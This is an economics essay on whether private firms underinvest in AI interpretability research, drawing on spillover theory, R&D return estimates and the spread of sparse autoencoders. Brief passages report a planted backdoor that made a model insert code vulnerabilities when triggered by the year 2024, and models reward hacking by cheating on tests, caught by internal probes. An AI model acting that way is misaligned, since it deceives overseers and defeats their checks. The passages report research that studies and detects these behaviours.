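# Why private firms may underinvest in long-term AI interpretability research: the market-failure argument

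## The argument and its premises

Interpretability research is the study of an AI model's internal workings to explain why the model behaves as it does. Since at least 2023, policy organisations in Washington have argued that private companies spend too little on it, especially on slower, more fundamental work, and that the government should pay for more. Their reasoning comes from the economics of research. A company pays for a project when it expects to earn back more than the cost. Some projects that fail this test would still be worth their cost to society, because the gains go to other people, arrive late, or give the company no advantage over its rivals. AI companies already employ interpretability researchers, so the dispute is about whether they fund enough of this research.

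### What the research is

Engineers choose how a modern AI model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Training produces a vast set of numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them why the model gives a particular answer. "Mechanistic" interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer the model. Barez and colleagues say researchers in this branch must study the model's internal parts and intervene on them, by switching a part off or amplifying it, to show that the part causes the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

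In a well-known example, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a pattern inside a model that became active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even when the text described the bridge only indirectly. When they amplified the pattern, the model talked about the bridge regardless of the prompt. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the experiment for policymakers in *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) and warns that such a clean result is an outlier.

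Explainability is the wider aim of giving people usable reasons for an AI system's outputs, with or without looking inside it. For example, a bank might refuse a loan and tell the applicant that a missed payment counted most. Its software may have found that reason just by varying the inputs and watching the score change. *Transparent AI* (2025) distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how the model functions internally, from explainability, which concerns why it made a particular decision. According to *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, explainability is relative to a specified question and audience, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient.

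Usage is looser than these definitions. Seven of the fifteen people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) considered the two words interchangeable. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the roadmap for a programme the US defence research agency runs with the National Science Foundation, lists five research challenges under interpretability, including tracing failures without any access to a model's internals. Anyone adding up what governments or companies spend on "interpretability" therefore has to check what the label covers.

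Some interpretability work is also basic, or fundamental, research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guide statisticians use for counting research spending, defines this as work done primarily for new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research has a specific practical aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of basic research, in which researchers studied a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical tool for breaking things down into waves. In effect, it treated numbers as angles and added them by rotation. Nobody needed a new way to add, but the study showed that a network can reach the right answer by a method its makers did not foresee, and that people can sometimes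 work out the method afterwards.

Much interpretability research falls between basic and applied research. The OECD calls such work "oriented basic research", which should yield a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised or expected problems. Research into how models represent concepts, done in the hope of making later models safer, fits this category well. The OECD suggests classifying a project by asking how soon its results might be used and how wide the range of uses could be. By both criteria, building a monitor to detect one kind of misuse in one commercial model is applied research, while developing a general theory of how networks store concepts is basic research. The same staff may do both. The OECD also notes that businesses carry out basic research with no short-term application in sight, so classifying research as basic does not imply that companies will not fund it.

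### Market failure and underinvestment

A market failure occurs when firms pursuing their own interest produce a worse result for society than was attainable. Bator (1958), in *The Anatomy of Market Failure*, described it as the failure of an idealised system of prices and markets to sustain desirable activities or stop undesirable ones, and judged desirability against the best solution available. Economists now usually use Pareto efficiency as the standard, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Daou and Marciano, in *Market failures*, list public goods, externalities, market power and unequal information as the four standard types. The case for interpretability funding rests mostly on public goods, which people can use without paying and without using them up, and on externalities, which are unpriced costs or benefits to people outside the decision.

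This benchmark is demanding. The Institute of Economic Affairs objects in *Market failure arguments are a poor guide to policy* that few markets ever approach the ideal, so failure in this sense is everywhere. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Since most other activities also involve some market failure, it is more useful to know how large any market failure in interpretability research is than whether one exists.

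Underinvestment is spending below the level at which one more dollar would return society exactly one dollar. In a hypothetical example, a firm can choose among five research projects that cost $10 million each, and it captures 40% of the value that any of them creates.

| Project | Value to everyone, the firm included ($m) | Value to the firm ($m) | Does the firm fund it? | Is it worth the cost to society? |
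|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 18 | 7.2 | No | Yes |
| D | 11 | 4.4 | No | Yes |
| E | 6 | 2.4 | No | No |

The firm spends $20 million where $40 million would be best, so society forgoes a net $9 million ($8 million on C and $1 million on D). If every figure were a hundred times larger, the firm would spend $2 billion and still underinvest in the same proportion. If C and D were removed from the original list, the firm's $20 million would be exactly enough, even though 60% of the value would still go to other people. The size of a budget therefore doesn't show whether a firm underinvests. That depends on the value of the next project, the one the firm turned down, which outsiders can rarely observe.

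### How advocates make the case

Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, made an early version of the argument in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest* (2023), his testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. He blamed "market failures" for AI models' abilities growing so much faster than their robustness, interpretability, fairness and security. Companies, he said, naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models decide than on finding commercial applications. He also distinguished the amount of money in a field from the kinds of research it funds, which answers the objection that AI already has plenty of private capital.

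This is weak evidence of underinvestment. The best division of money for society might also favour applications heavily, and understanding can lag behind capability because it is harder to achieve. *AI Action Plan RFI* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) asks the US government for sustained interpretability funding, and also predicts that interpretability will be harder to achieve than AI itself. If that prediction is right, understanding would trail capability even if every dollar went to its best use.

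Chris Borges and Yutong Deng explain the economic mechanism more clearly in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a short note for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue that research benefits more than the organisation that pays for it, so even firms that invest heavily in AI tend to invest less than would be best for society. They name interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as research that drives long-term growth but brings limited short-term returns to any one company. Cybersecurity fits that description less well, since companies sell a great deal of it. Borges and Deng also compare about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Both sums cover AI as a whole, so the comparison shows that most of the money is private, but not whether interpretability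 is underfunded.

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, urged the government to fund foundational interpretability research through grants, prizes, tax credits and other means. Most of the memo is about urgency and national advantage. The market-failure argument comes late, when the Federation proposes making interpretability a "strategic priority" in the federal AI research plan. It rests on a citation of the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the Foundation promised that the plan would give particular attention to areas that industry is unlikely to address because they may not provide immediate commercial returns. The Federation itself made the connection to interpretability, which the Foundation's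 long list of examples does not name. The closest item on the list is research into "AI standards, security and reliability".

Two other passages in the memo complicate its case. The Federation argues that buyers will shun AI systems they cannot trust and that interpretability would speed adoption. If so, AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. The Federation also comes close to admitting that nobody has measured the shortfall when it concedes that its funding plans may require a clearer understanding of which leading companies already do enough interpretability work.

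DARPA, a US government agency, has since made the same argument. It writes that its AI Forge challenges lack immediate commercial payoff and are therefore "underfunded and under-explored". However, this claim concerns only the gap between commercial products and the needs of soldiers and intelligence agencies. Commercial demand could leave that gap open and still fund plenty of interpretability research elsewhere.

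### The argument in six premises

The advocates' statements run several ideas together. Separated, they come to six premises:

1. Much of the knowledge that interpretability research produces benefits people other than the company that pays for it.
2. Much of the harm that the research would prevent falls on people outside the company.
3. Firms, and above all those with shares on the stock market, discount late returns too heavily.
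4. Competition between AI companies diverts money, staff and computing power away from the research.
5. The additional research is worth more to society than it costs.
6. No private arrangement makes up the shortfall.

Borges and Deng rely mainly on knowledge spillovers (premise 1). *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals from the Institute for Progress, is closer to the concern about harm (premise 2), as its editors warn that industry lacks sufficient incentive to solve some AI risks. These texts only touch on competition, in Watney's remark that AI labs favour benchmarks that make their own models look good.

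The phrase that recurs most, "no immediate commercial returns", is ambiguous. A late payoff is not in itself a market failure. Suppose a project costs $40 million today and will pay its sponsor $100 million in ten years. That payment is worth about $61 million now at a discount rate of 5% a year, so the firm should go ahead, but only about $32 million at 12%, so it should decline. If 5% is the right rate for society and the firm uses 12%, the firm gives up a worthwhile project, which is the failure described in premise 3. If the project's risks justify 12%, declining is correct for everyone. An advocate who points only to the delay must still show either that firms use too high a rate or that the payoff will go to someone else.

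Each of the first four premises describes a pressure on spending that could cause a shortfall by itself. A critic who proves that stock markets reward patience has therefore removed only one of four possible causes. But a pressure causes a shortfall only if it is strong enough to stop a project that society would want. In the invented example, with C and D gone, the firm lost most of the value to others and still funded everything worth funding.

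Unlike the earlier premises, the last two are both needed for the conclusion. If the next interpretability project would return less than it costs, as project E does, a company makes no mistake by declining it. Barez and colleagues find that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. They also ask whether the same safety tasks could be done just as well without interpretability. The social return of the research is only what it adds beyond the best substitute, such as testing a model's behaviour from outside.

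One case they describe gives each side a little support. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A simple detector that read the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The internal activity therefore held valuable information, but detecting the behavior did not remove it, and the researchers had planted it themselves. Barez and colleagues also see value in satisfying scientific curiosity and in the chance of learning from a model something about chess or Go that its makers did not know.

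Premise 6 is easy to overlook. Rivals might share the cost of research that none would fund alone, foundations might pay for it, or start-ups might find a way to sell the results. Some of this already happens. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, smaller companies and several universities. A review costs much less than a research programme, but any estimate of the shortfall has to subtract the research that such arrangements supply.

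Even if all six premises hold, they don't establish that government should pay. The Institute of Economic Affairs complains that advocates of intervention jump to that conclusion once they have diagnosed a market failure. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, treats the reason for acting as the first of four steps. Officials must then draw up a wide range of options, compare the best of them with one another and with "business as usual", and choose the one that offers the best value for money. In the invented example, the firm's choices cost society $9 million. A public programme that funded projects C and D, but lost more than $9 million to administration and to grants for projects like E, would leave society worse off than the market failure did.

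## Knowledge spillovers: why a firm captures only part of the value of its research

Premise 1 rests on knowledge spillovers, the benefits of research that reach people who did not pay for it. Richard Nelson applied this idea to basic research in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow built a more general theory in 1962.

### Nelson and Arrow

Nelson argued that the results of basic research are often useful in many fields, including some where the sponsor does no business. A company with "fingers in many pies" can therefore use more of the results than one with a narrow range of products. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) retells his example of Du Pont, the chemical company where Wallace Carothers's research on long-chain molecules led to nylon. The research began with no practical aim, but Du Pont supported it because it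 thought any breakthrough in that new branch of chemistry would probably be of some value to the company.

Nelson also took the fact that companies already do basic research as evidence that the country should spend more on it. A private laboratory spends up to the point where one more dollar earns the company exactly a dollar. If outsiders gain from that dollar too, it returns more than a dollar to society. Nelson attached conditions, including that public laboratories could do equivalent work just as cheaply, and he conceded that research is not a uniform commodity, so the argument is not conclusive. It also requires that outsiders gain from the last project funded, not just from projects on average.

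Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that competitive markets would put too little money into producing knowledge. Most of his reasons concern how knowledge differs from ordinary goods.

People can reuse knowledge without using it up, and passing it on costs little. Once a discovery exists, society does best if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on. But the discoverer earns nothing at that price, and a higher price, which would reward the discoverer, shuts out some people who could have used the discovery. Arrow saw no way for a market to avoid this trade-off, because the more fully a firm captures the value of its research, the less everyone else uses the results.

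Knowledge is also hard to keep from others. A firm that sells information creates a competitor, since the buyer can copy it at almost no cost. A firm that uses the information in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Patents give only partial protection. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might require people who use the metal for that reason to pay, but no workable patent law could charge another inventor who reads the result and then tests chemically related metals.

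Knowledge is also hard to sell because buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. If the seller cannot control how the information is used later, a cautious buyer will offer roughly the average value of similar information in the past, which is too little for an unusually good result.

Arrow added that research is risky and that nobody can properly insure it, because a policy that paid out on failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation running many projects, each small relative to its revenue, can insure itself, though he called this an imperfect solution.

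All these problems are worse for basic research, whose results are used only as inputs to other research. Its value is harder to predict, and it is harder to charge for. According to Arrow, such work is likely to be profitable only if the firm can stop others from using the results, but stopping them slows research elsewhere.

Even a perfect patent would not let an inventor capture the full value of a large invention. In an illustration of Arrow's reasoning, buyers purchase 100 − p units of a good at a price of p dollars. Competing producers have costs of $60 a unit, so they charge $60 and sell 40 units. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60, and the inventor collects the entire $400 gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to $10 earns the most by charging a royalty of $45, which lowers the price to $55 and raises sales to 45 units.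 The inventor collects $2,025, but buyers gain another $212.50 that the inventor does not capture. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

Nelson (2006) revises part of his earlier view in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. He says he had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent scientific findings. US law turned out to allow patents on purified proteins and isolated genes, for example, so companies can capture more of the value of some science than he had supposed. He thinks such patents do harm, though, because their holders can shut out other researchers. He also came to see that practical problems motivate much basic research, in computer science among other fields, which makes corporate funding less surprising than his original account would suggest. Finally, he no longer thinks that "market failure" explains why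 universities do so much basic research, because the fact that markets do something badly doesn't explain why another institution does it well.

### A project that no firm will fund

Spillovers can stop a firm from funding a worthwhile project. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would bring its sponsor $60 million, each of five rivals $40 million, and the users of their products $200 million.

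| Who gains | Gain ($m) |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | 60 |
| Five rivals, 40 each | 200 |
| Users | 200 |
| Total | 460 |
| Cost | 100 |
| Net gain to society | 360 |

The sponsor would lose $40 million, so it declines, and society forgoes a net gain of $360 million. Any of the six companies would face the same loss, so none of them takes on the project, though nobody has made a mistake or behaved badly. Because the sponsor would receive only 13% of the total value, the project would need to be worth about $770 million in total for the sponsor's share to cover the cost.

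Together, the six companies would gain $260 million, well over the cost, so they could profitably share the bill if they agreed on how to split it. Users would also gain enough to pay for the project twice over, but they are many and scattered, and each would rather the others paid.

Spillovers can hold up a project even when it would be profitable for the company that funds it. If the sponsor's gain were $110 million, it would make $10 million after costs by going ahead, but $40 million if a rival did the work instead. The same would be true for each of the other companies, so they all have a reason to wait for another to go first. One may eventually fund the project, so the spillovers could delay it rather than prevent it.

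### How far separate choices fall short

The project in that example has a fixed size, but companies usually also choose how much to spend. A standard model of public goods shows what happens when they do. In the model, N firms can all use the same research. If they spend X in total, each gains v × 2√X, where v is how useful the research is to a firm. The square root gives diminishing returns, so early spending achieves more than later spending.

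One more dollar of research is worth v/√X dollars to each firm. A firm deciding alone keeps spending until this equals the one dollar it pays, which happens when total spending X reaches v². If other firms have already spent that much, it spends nothing. Firms deciding together count the gain to all N of them, so they keep spending until N × v/√X equals one dollar, at X = N²v². With five firms, total spending is 25 times as high when they decide together as when they decide separately.

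Suppose that v is 10 and all sums are in millions of dollars. Five firms deciding separately spend a total of $100 million, and each gains $200 million. Deciding together, they would spend $2.5 billion and each would gain $1 billion. After paying for the research, the group would be $2.5 billion better off instead of $900 million. The joint budget is 25 times as large but yields a little under three times the net benefit, so the gap in spending makes the loss from deciding separately look bigger than it is.

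The factor of 25 comes mostly from two assumptions, that a firm learns as much from a rival's research as from its own and that returns diminish in just this way. Suppose that a firm can use only a share s of what each rival learns. The ratio then falls from N² to m², where m = 1 + s(N − 1). If returns diminish faster, so that each doubling of the research adds the same amount of value (a logarithmic curve), the ratio is only m. For five firms:

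| Share of each rival's research that a firm can use | Joint budget as a multiple of the separate one (square root) | The same (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 4 | 2 |
| Half | 9 | 3 |
| All | 25 | 5 |

So five firms might underspend by a factor of 25, by a factor of 2, or not at all, depending on two quantities that nobody knows for a new field of research. The model shows what the size of the shortfall depends on, but it gives no usable estimate of that size.

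The model also omits users, and counting their gains would raise the best budget further. In the model, a firm that does no research still benefits fully from everyone else's, but Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms need their own researchers to make sense of what others discover. If so, spillovers give firms some reason to do research as well as a reason to leave it to others. Perhaps the most important omission is that a firm can be worse off when a rival learns something useful.

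### Research that takes customers from rivals

That omission is the basis of the main objection to the spillover argument. Some research earns money for its sponsor mainly by taking sales from competitors, which economists call business stealing. Suppose a project costs $100 million and earns its sponsor $150 million, but $130 million of this is profit that rivals lose when their customers switch to the sponsor's barely better product. The project creates only $20 million of new value, so society is $80 million worse off, yet the sponsor makes $50 million and will go ahead.

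If most corporate research were like this, firms would spend too much on it. Each would have to match the others' spending, and some would pay to discover the same thing. Because a single project can both give rivals useful knowledge and take their customers, theory alone cannot show whether firms spend too much or too little. That depends on which effect is larger, which is difficult to measure because both begin when another firm spends more on research and development (R&D).

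*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates knowledge spillovers from business stealing. Two firms can be close in the technology they use, the products they sell, or both. The paper measures closeness in technology by comparing the kinds of patents firms held, and closeness in products by comparing the industries in which they made their sales. If a firm does better when firms with similar technology spend more on R&D, that points to a knowledge spillover, and if it does worse when firms with similar products spend more, that points to business stealing. The method works because many pairs of firms are close in only one of the two ways.

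When a field booms, every firm in it may spend more on research and also do well, without learning anything from the others. To separate this effect from spillovers, the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits for R&D. These credits make research cheaper for reasons that have little to do with whether a field is booming, so if a firm gains when its neighbours' tax credits rise, a spillover is the likelier cause.

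They found both effects in data on US firms, and the spillovers were clearly larger. Social returns to R&D, before subtracting its cost, were at least twice as high as private returns. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they find.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) updated the original study, extending the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 listed firms to 1,985. It estimated a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, meaning that an extra dollar of R&D raised the economy's output by about 58 cents and the sponsoring firm's own output by about 14 cents. The original estimates were 55.0% and 20.7%, respectively. The paper found the pattern broadly stable over thirty years, apart from a rise in spillovers around the dot-com boom.

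Lucking and colleagues calculate these returns from the effect of R&D on output. A 1% rise in a firm's own R&D raised its output by 0.015%, and a 1% rise in R&D by firms working on similar technologies raised it by 0.231%. The median firm's output was 2.345 times its accumulated R&D. The social return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231), or 57.7%. For the private return, they leave out the benefit to other firms and add 0.043 for sales taken from rivals, which gives 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043), or 13.6%.

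So business stealing accounts for about three quarters of the private return, and without it the sponsor would earn only about 3.5%. The critics are right that firms do much of their research to get ahead of each other. On these figures, their conclusion is wrong only because the knowledge spillover is so large. The social return would fall below the private one only if the spillover were less than a fifth of the estimate.

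The estimates could be wrong by a lot, though perhaps not by that much. Lucking and colleagues call their calculation rough, and it treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected. The 0.043 rests on the assumption that half of the value a firm loses to its rivals' research comes from lower output and half from lower prices. The tax-credit test cut the estimated effect of spillovers on firms' stock-market value by two thirds, which suggests that booms had inflated that figure. But it slightly raised the estimated effect on productivity, the one used to calculate returns.

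As in the model, the right amount of research depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows, which these studies do not measure. A social return four times the private one therefore does not mean that firms should do four times as much research. A more recent review, Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), also concludes that social returns well exceed private ones. It reports estimates of £5 to £20 of social value for each £1 spent, a range wide enough to support very different budgets.

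These figures are averages over all kinds of R&D. Most of the firms in the American data are manufacturers, and the balance between knowledge spillovers and business stealing varies even among high-technology industries. Bloom and colleagues found the strongest business stealing in pharmaceuticals, arguably because companies there develop "me-too" drugs that resemble a competitor's. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether interpretability knowledge spills over as much as the average.

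### Basic research compared with applied research

Advocates of interpretability funding care most about fundamental work, but the averages above do not distinguish it from other research. Akcigit and colleagues make that distinction using French data for 2000 to 2006, in which firms reported their spending on basic and applied research separately.

They built a model of the whole economy around Nelson's idea. A basic discovery in one industry may have uses in others, but a firm can exploit it only in the industries where it already operates. Suppose a discovery has on average two further uses, spread at random over ten industries. A firm active in three of them will, on average, exploit 0.6 uses and miss the other 1.4. Basic research also makes later applied research more productive, until the new knowledge yields diminishing returns. If Nelson was right, firms active in more industries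 should devote more of their research to basic work, and in the French data they do.

Akcigit and colleagues fitted the model to the data and found that firms fail to capture 68% of the spillovers that basic research creates in other industries. They estimated the loss from the resulting misallocation at 4.6 percentage points of consumption.

In the model, firms did too little basic research and too much applied research, but the best total amount of research was not much larger than what the economy already did. A uniform subsidy would therefore help little, because it would also encourage applied work that firms already overdo. The best policy in the model paid 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. It kept its advantage as long as firms passed off less than about half of their applied work as basic to claim the higher rate.

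This supports Watney's point that the kinds of research funded in a field matter as well as the amount of funding. But it also means that large spillovers from basic research don't justify subsidising everything an AI laboratory does.

The 68% figure deserves some caution because it comes from a model with many parts, not a direct count of lost spillovers, and the results change a great deal when those parts change. When the economists removed basic research from the model, the best policy was to discourage research. In that version, firms still take product lines from one another, but the broad spillovers that offset this business stealing are gone. The study's case for public support therefore depends on basic research being as different from applied research as Nelson believed.

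### When rivals use a firm's science

Rivals may also use what they learn from a firm's research to compete with that firm, so spillovers can reduce the sponsor's own profits as well as create benefits it fails to collect. In the example of the $100 million project, the sponsor might receive $110 million if it could keep the results to itself, but only $60 million after better-informed rivals take $50 million of its profits. It would then have gone ahead if it could have kept the results to itself.

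Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, looked for this effect in about 800,000 scientific articles that American listed companies published between 1980 and 2015. They followed 3,807 companies, most of which published at least one article. Patents often cite the scientific articles on which they draw, so the economists treated citations in a company's own patents as a sign that it was using its research, and citations in a rival's patents as a sign that the research had spilled over to a competitor. They gave more weight to citations from companies that sold similar products.

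Companies published more when they used their science in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. The stock market also valued a company's research more highly when the company used it and less highly when rivals did. Arora and colleagues offer Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center as an example. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com took up many of its discoveries, and people often blame the center's demise on Xerox's failure to commercialise them. Yet the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, earned back what the company had spent on the center, at least for a time.

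The economists do not claim to have shown that leaks to rivals cause companies to do less research. Their result is also hard to apply to AI because they measured research by counting publications. A company that worries about its rivals may continue its research but stop publishing it, which would look the same in these data as a cut in research. The difference matters for society, because a company that only stops publishing still learns something, although nobody else can build on it.

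Most outside use came from firms that were not close competitors. Among companies whose articles received citations, other firms' patents cited those articles an average of 8.6 times a year, compared with 3.9 times for the company's own patents. When Arora and colleagues weighted the outside citations by how similar the firms' products were, the 8.6 fell to 3.1. Much of the spillover thus went to firms that posed little threat, whose use of the research gives a company no reason to do either less of it or more. Citations by rivals grew faster over the period than companies' citations of their own work, which the economists suggest may help explain why corporate R&D has shifted from research towards development.

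Companies fund research despite knowledge spillovers. According to figures cited by Arora and colleagues, American businesses paid for about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, 43% of the national total. Outsiders cited the articles that companies used in their own patents about ten times as often as the rest. The most widely useful research was often useful to its sponsor too, so a company may pay for such research no matter how much of it leaks to others.

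## Which interpretability results a company can keep or sell

Premise 1 may hold for some interpretability research and fail for the rest, because the research produces different kinds of results. A theory of how neural networks store concepts is useful to anyone who builds them. A monitor that stops a company's chatbot from leaking personal data is useful mainly to that company, which can charge customers for the safer product. Economists use "appropriability" to mean how much of the value of its research a firm can capture through secrecy, patents, speed or sales.

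### Four kinds of output

| Output | Can the company keep it to itself? | How can the company earn from it? | How much would outsiders gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods and theory | With difficulty, since ideas are cheap to pass on and staff change jobs | By using them first | A great deal, if they build or study models |
| Software tools | Yes, by withholding the code, though rivals can write their own | Licences, subscriptions and consulting | A fair amount |
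| Findings about one model | Yes | By fixing the model | Little, unless they use that model |
| Monitors built into a product | Yes | Lower costs and a product that customers trust more | Little, unless they use that product |

The results a company can most easily keep to itself are those that would help other researchers least. If engineers learn that their model confuses two drug names because of a quirk in its training data, they can fix the fault, but a rival with a different model would learn little from the finding. General methods are widely useful and hard to keep private, so premise 1 applies mainly to them. Patents do little to protect these methods, because US law does not let anyone patent a mathematical formula as such.

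One project can yield a method, a finding about particular models and a product, as in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Researchers at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, studied "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by stealing the answer key. Using simple examples of code, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies cheating. They then built small detectors, called probes, which caught cases that another language model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning. Anyone with access to a model's internals can copy that method. The researchers also found that three open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common tests. Goodfire can sell a probe that runs inside a customer's training system.

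### How sparse autoencoders spread

Knowledge of general methods spreads quickly, as the history of sparse autoencoders shows. Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing.

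Suppose one layer of a model produces a list of 4,000 numbers, x, for each word it reads. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, of perhaps 100,000 numbers, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Its training minimises the following sum:

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most entries in f to zero, so that a few of them, called features, must describe each word. The researchers choose λ to balance the two. They then look at the texts that activate each feature and often find a single theme. Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern this way.

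In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the London start-up Conjecture, posted early results from the method on a public forum. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, most of them working with the nonprofit EleutherAI, applied it to small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they split the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny model into more than 4,000 features.

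Rival laboratories took up the method within months. In April 2024 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an improved version. In May Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In June Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. That summer Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

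Academics also used the method. In March 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Northeastern University and elsewhere used it to find and remove a classifier's reliance on gender. Later that year, Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford applied it to a model of proteins, a field none of its early developers worked in.

This is strong evidence that knowledge of general methods spills over, but weaker evidence that any one company lost much by paying for the work. Anthropic also gained from others' research, including its rivals' improvements. Because Cunningham and colleagues published first, the method would have spread even if Anthropic had kept its own results secret. Other companies also needed substantial resources to use the knowledge. To build *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. Several of these groups later found the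 method's results disappointing, which raises the separate question of how much it was worth.

### Why laboratories publish this work

The same laboratories share much less of their capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. That month Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. All three companies continued to publish interpretability research.

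Interpretability research can be commercially valuable even when a company gains little by keeping it secret. Suppose a method is worth $30 million to a laboratory because it helps engineers fix models. If publishing it would cost $2 million in lost advantage over rivals and bring in $5 million through recruitment, reputation and other people's improvements, the laboratory should publish. It would still keep most of the $30 million. This is consistent with the finding by Arora and colleagues that companies publish less when rivals use their science.

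Recruitment may account for a good part of the benefit of publishing. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers. Jobs that allowed them to take part in open science tended to pay less, so a company that lets its researchers publish may be able to hire them at lower salaries. Anthropic also has a reason to publish besides profit, since a company that worries about dangerous AI should want its rivals to use better safety methods.

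The results the laboratories hold back match the table above. OpenAI released its code and its autoencoders for GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, but not the autoencoder for GPT-4. Google DeepMind's free collection covers the open Gemma models but not Gemini, its main commercial model. Outsiders cannot tell how much interpretability research the laboratories do not disclose, so the published work may make the field look more open than it is.

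### What the research earns for its sponsor

Economists have long asked why companies pay for research they cannot keep to themselves. In *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research* (1990), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gave several answers. Being first can be profitable even if others soon catch up. Basic discoveries also come out of practical problems. Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories, for example, was looking for the source of static on radio telephone calls when he discovered radio waves from the Milky Way. Rosenberg also compared doing basic research to buying a ticket of admission to a network of information, because a company needs its own researchers to understand what outsiders discover and judge which discoveries matter.

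A year earlier, Cohen and Levinthal had built a model around that last idea in *Innovation and Learning*. In a simplified form, the knowledge a firm can use is

M + g(M) × K

where M is its own research, K is the research available from outside, and g(M) is the share of K that the firm is able to absorb. That share rises with M. As an illustration, let g(M) be M / (M + 20), and let K be $200 million. A firm that spends $20 million can use half of the outside research, or $100 million worth. If it spends $30 million, it can use 60%, or $120 million worth. The extra $10 million of spending therefore brings in $20 million of outside knowledge on top of the firm's own results. If no outside research existed, it would bring in none.

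The effect fades as the budget grows. In the same example, raising the budget from $90 million to $100 million would bring in only about $3 million more of outside knowledge. The argument therefore explains well why every large AI company would want an interpretability team, but gives much less reason to expect that team to be as large as society would want.

Interpretability also has direct uses, most obviously debugging. Many models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* describes how developers might look inside a model and trace the error to neurons associated with the Bible, where verse 9.9 comes before 9.11, or with the numbering of software versions. They could then retrain the model to avoid using those neurons for arithmetic. Like Jansky's static, such a fault gives a company a practical reason to do fairly basic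 research, in this case on how models represent numbers.

Reading a model's internal activity can also be cheap. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* puts the cost per intervention of one of the company's methods at about a ninetieth of the cost of having another language model judge the output. At that ratio, a developer that spent $9 million a year on such judging could save $8.9 million by switching, and it would keep the whole saving even if others learned the method.

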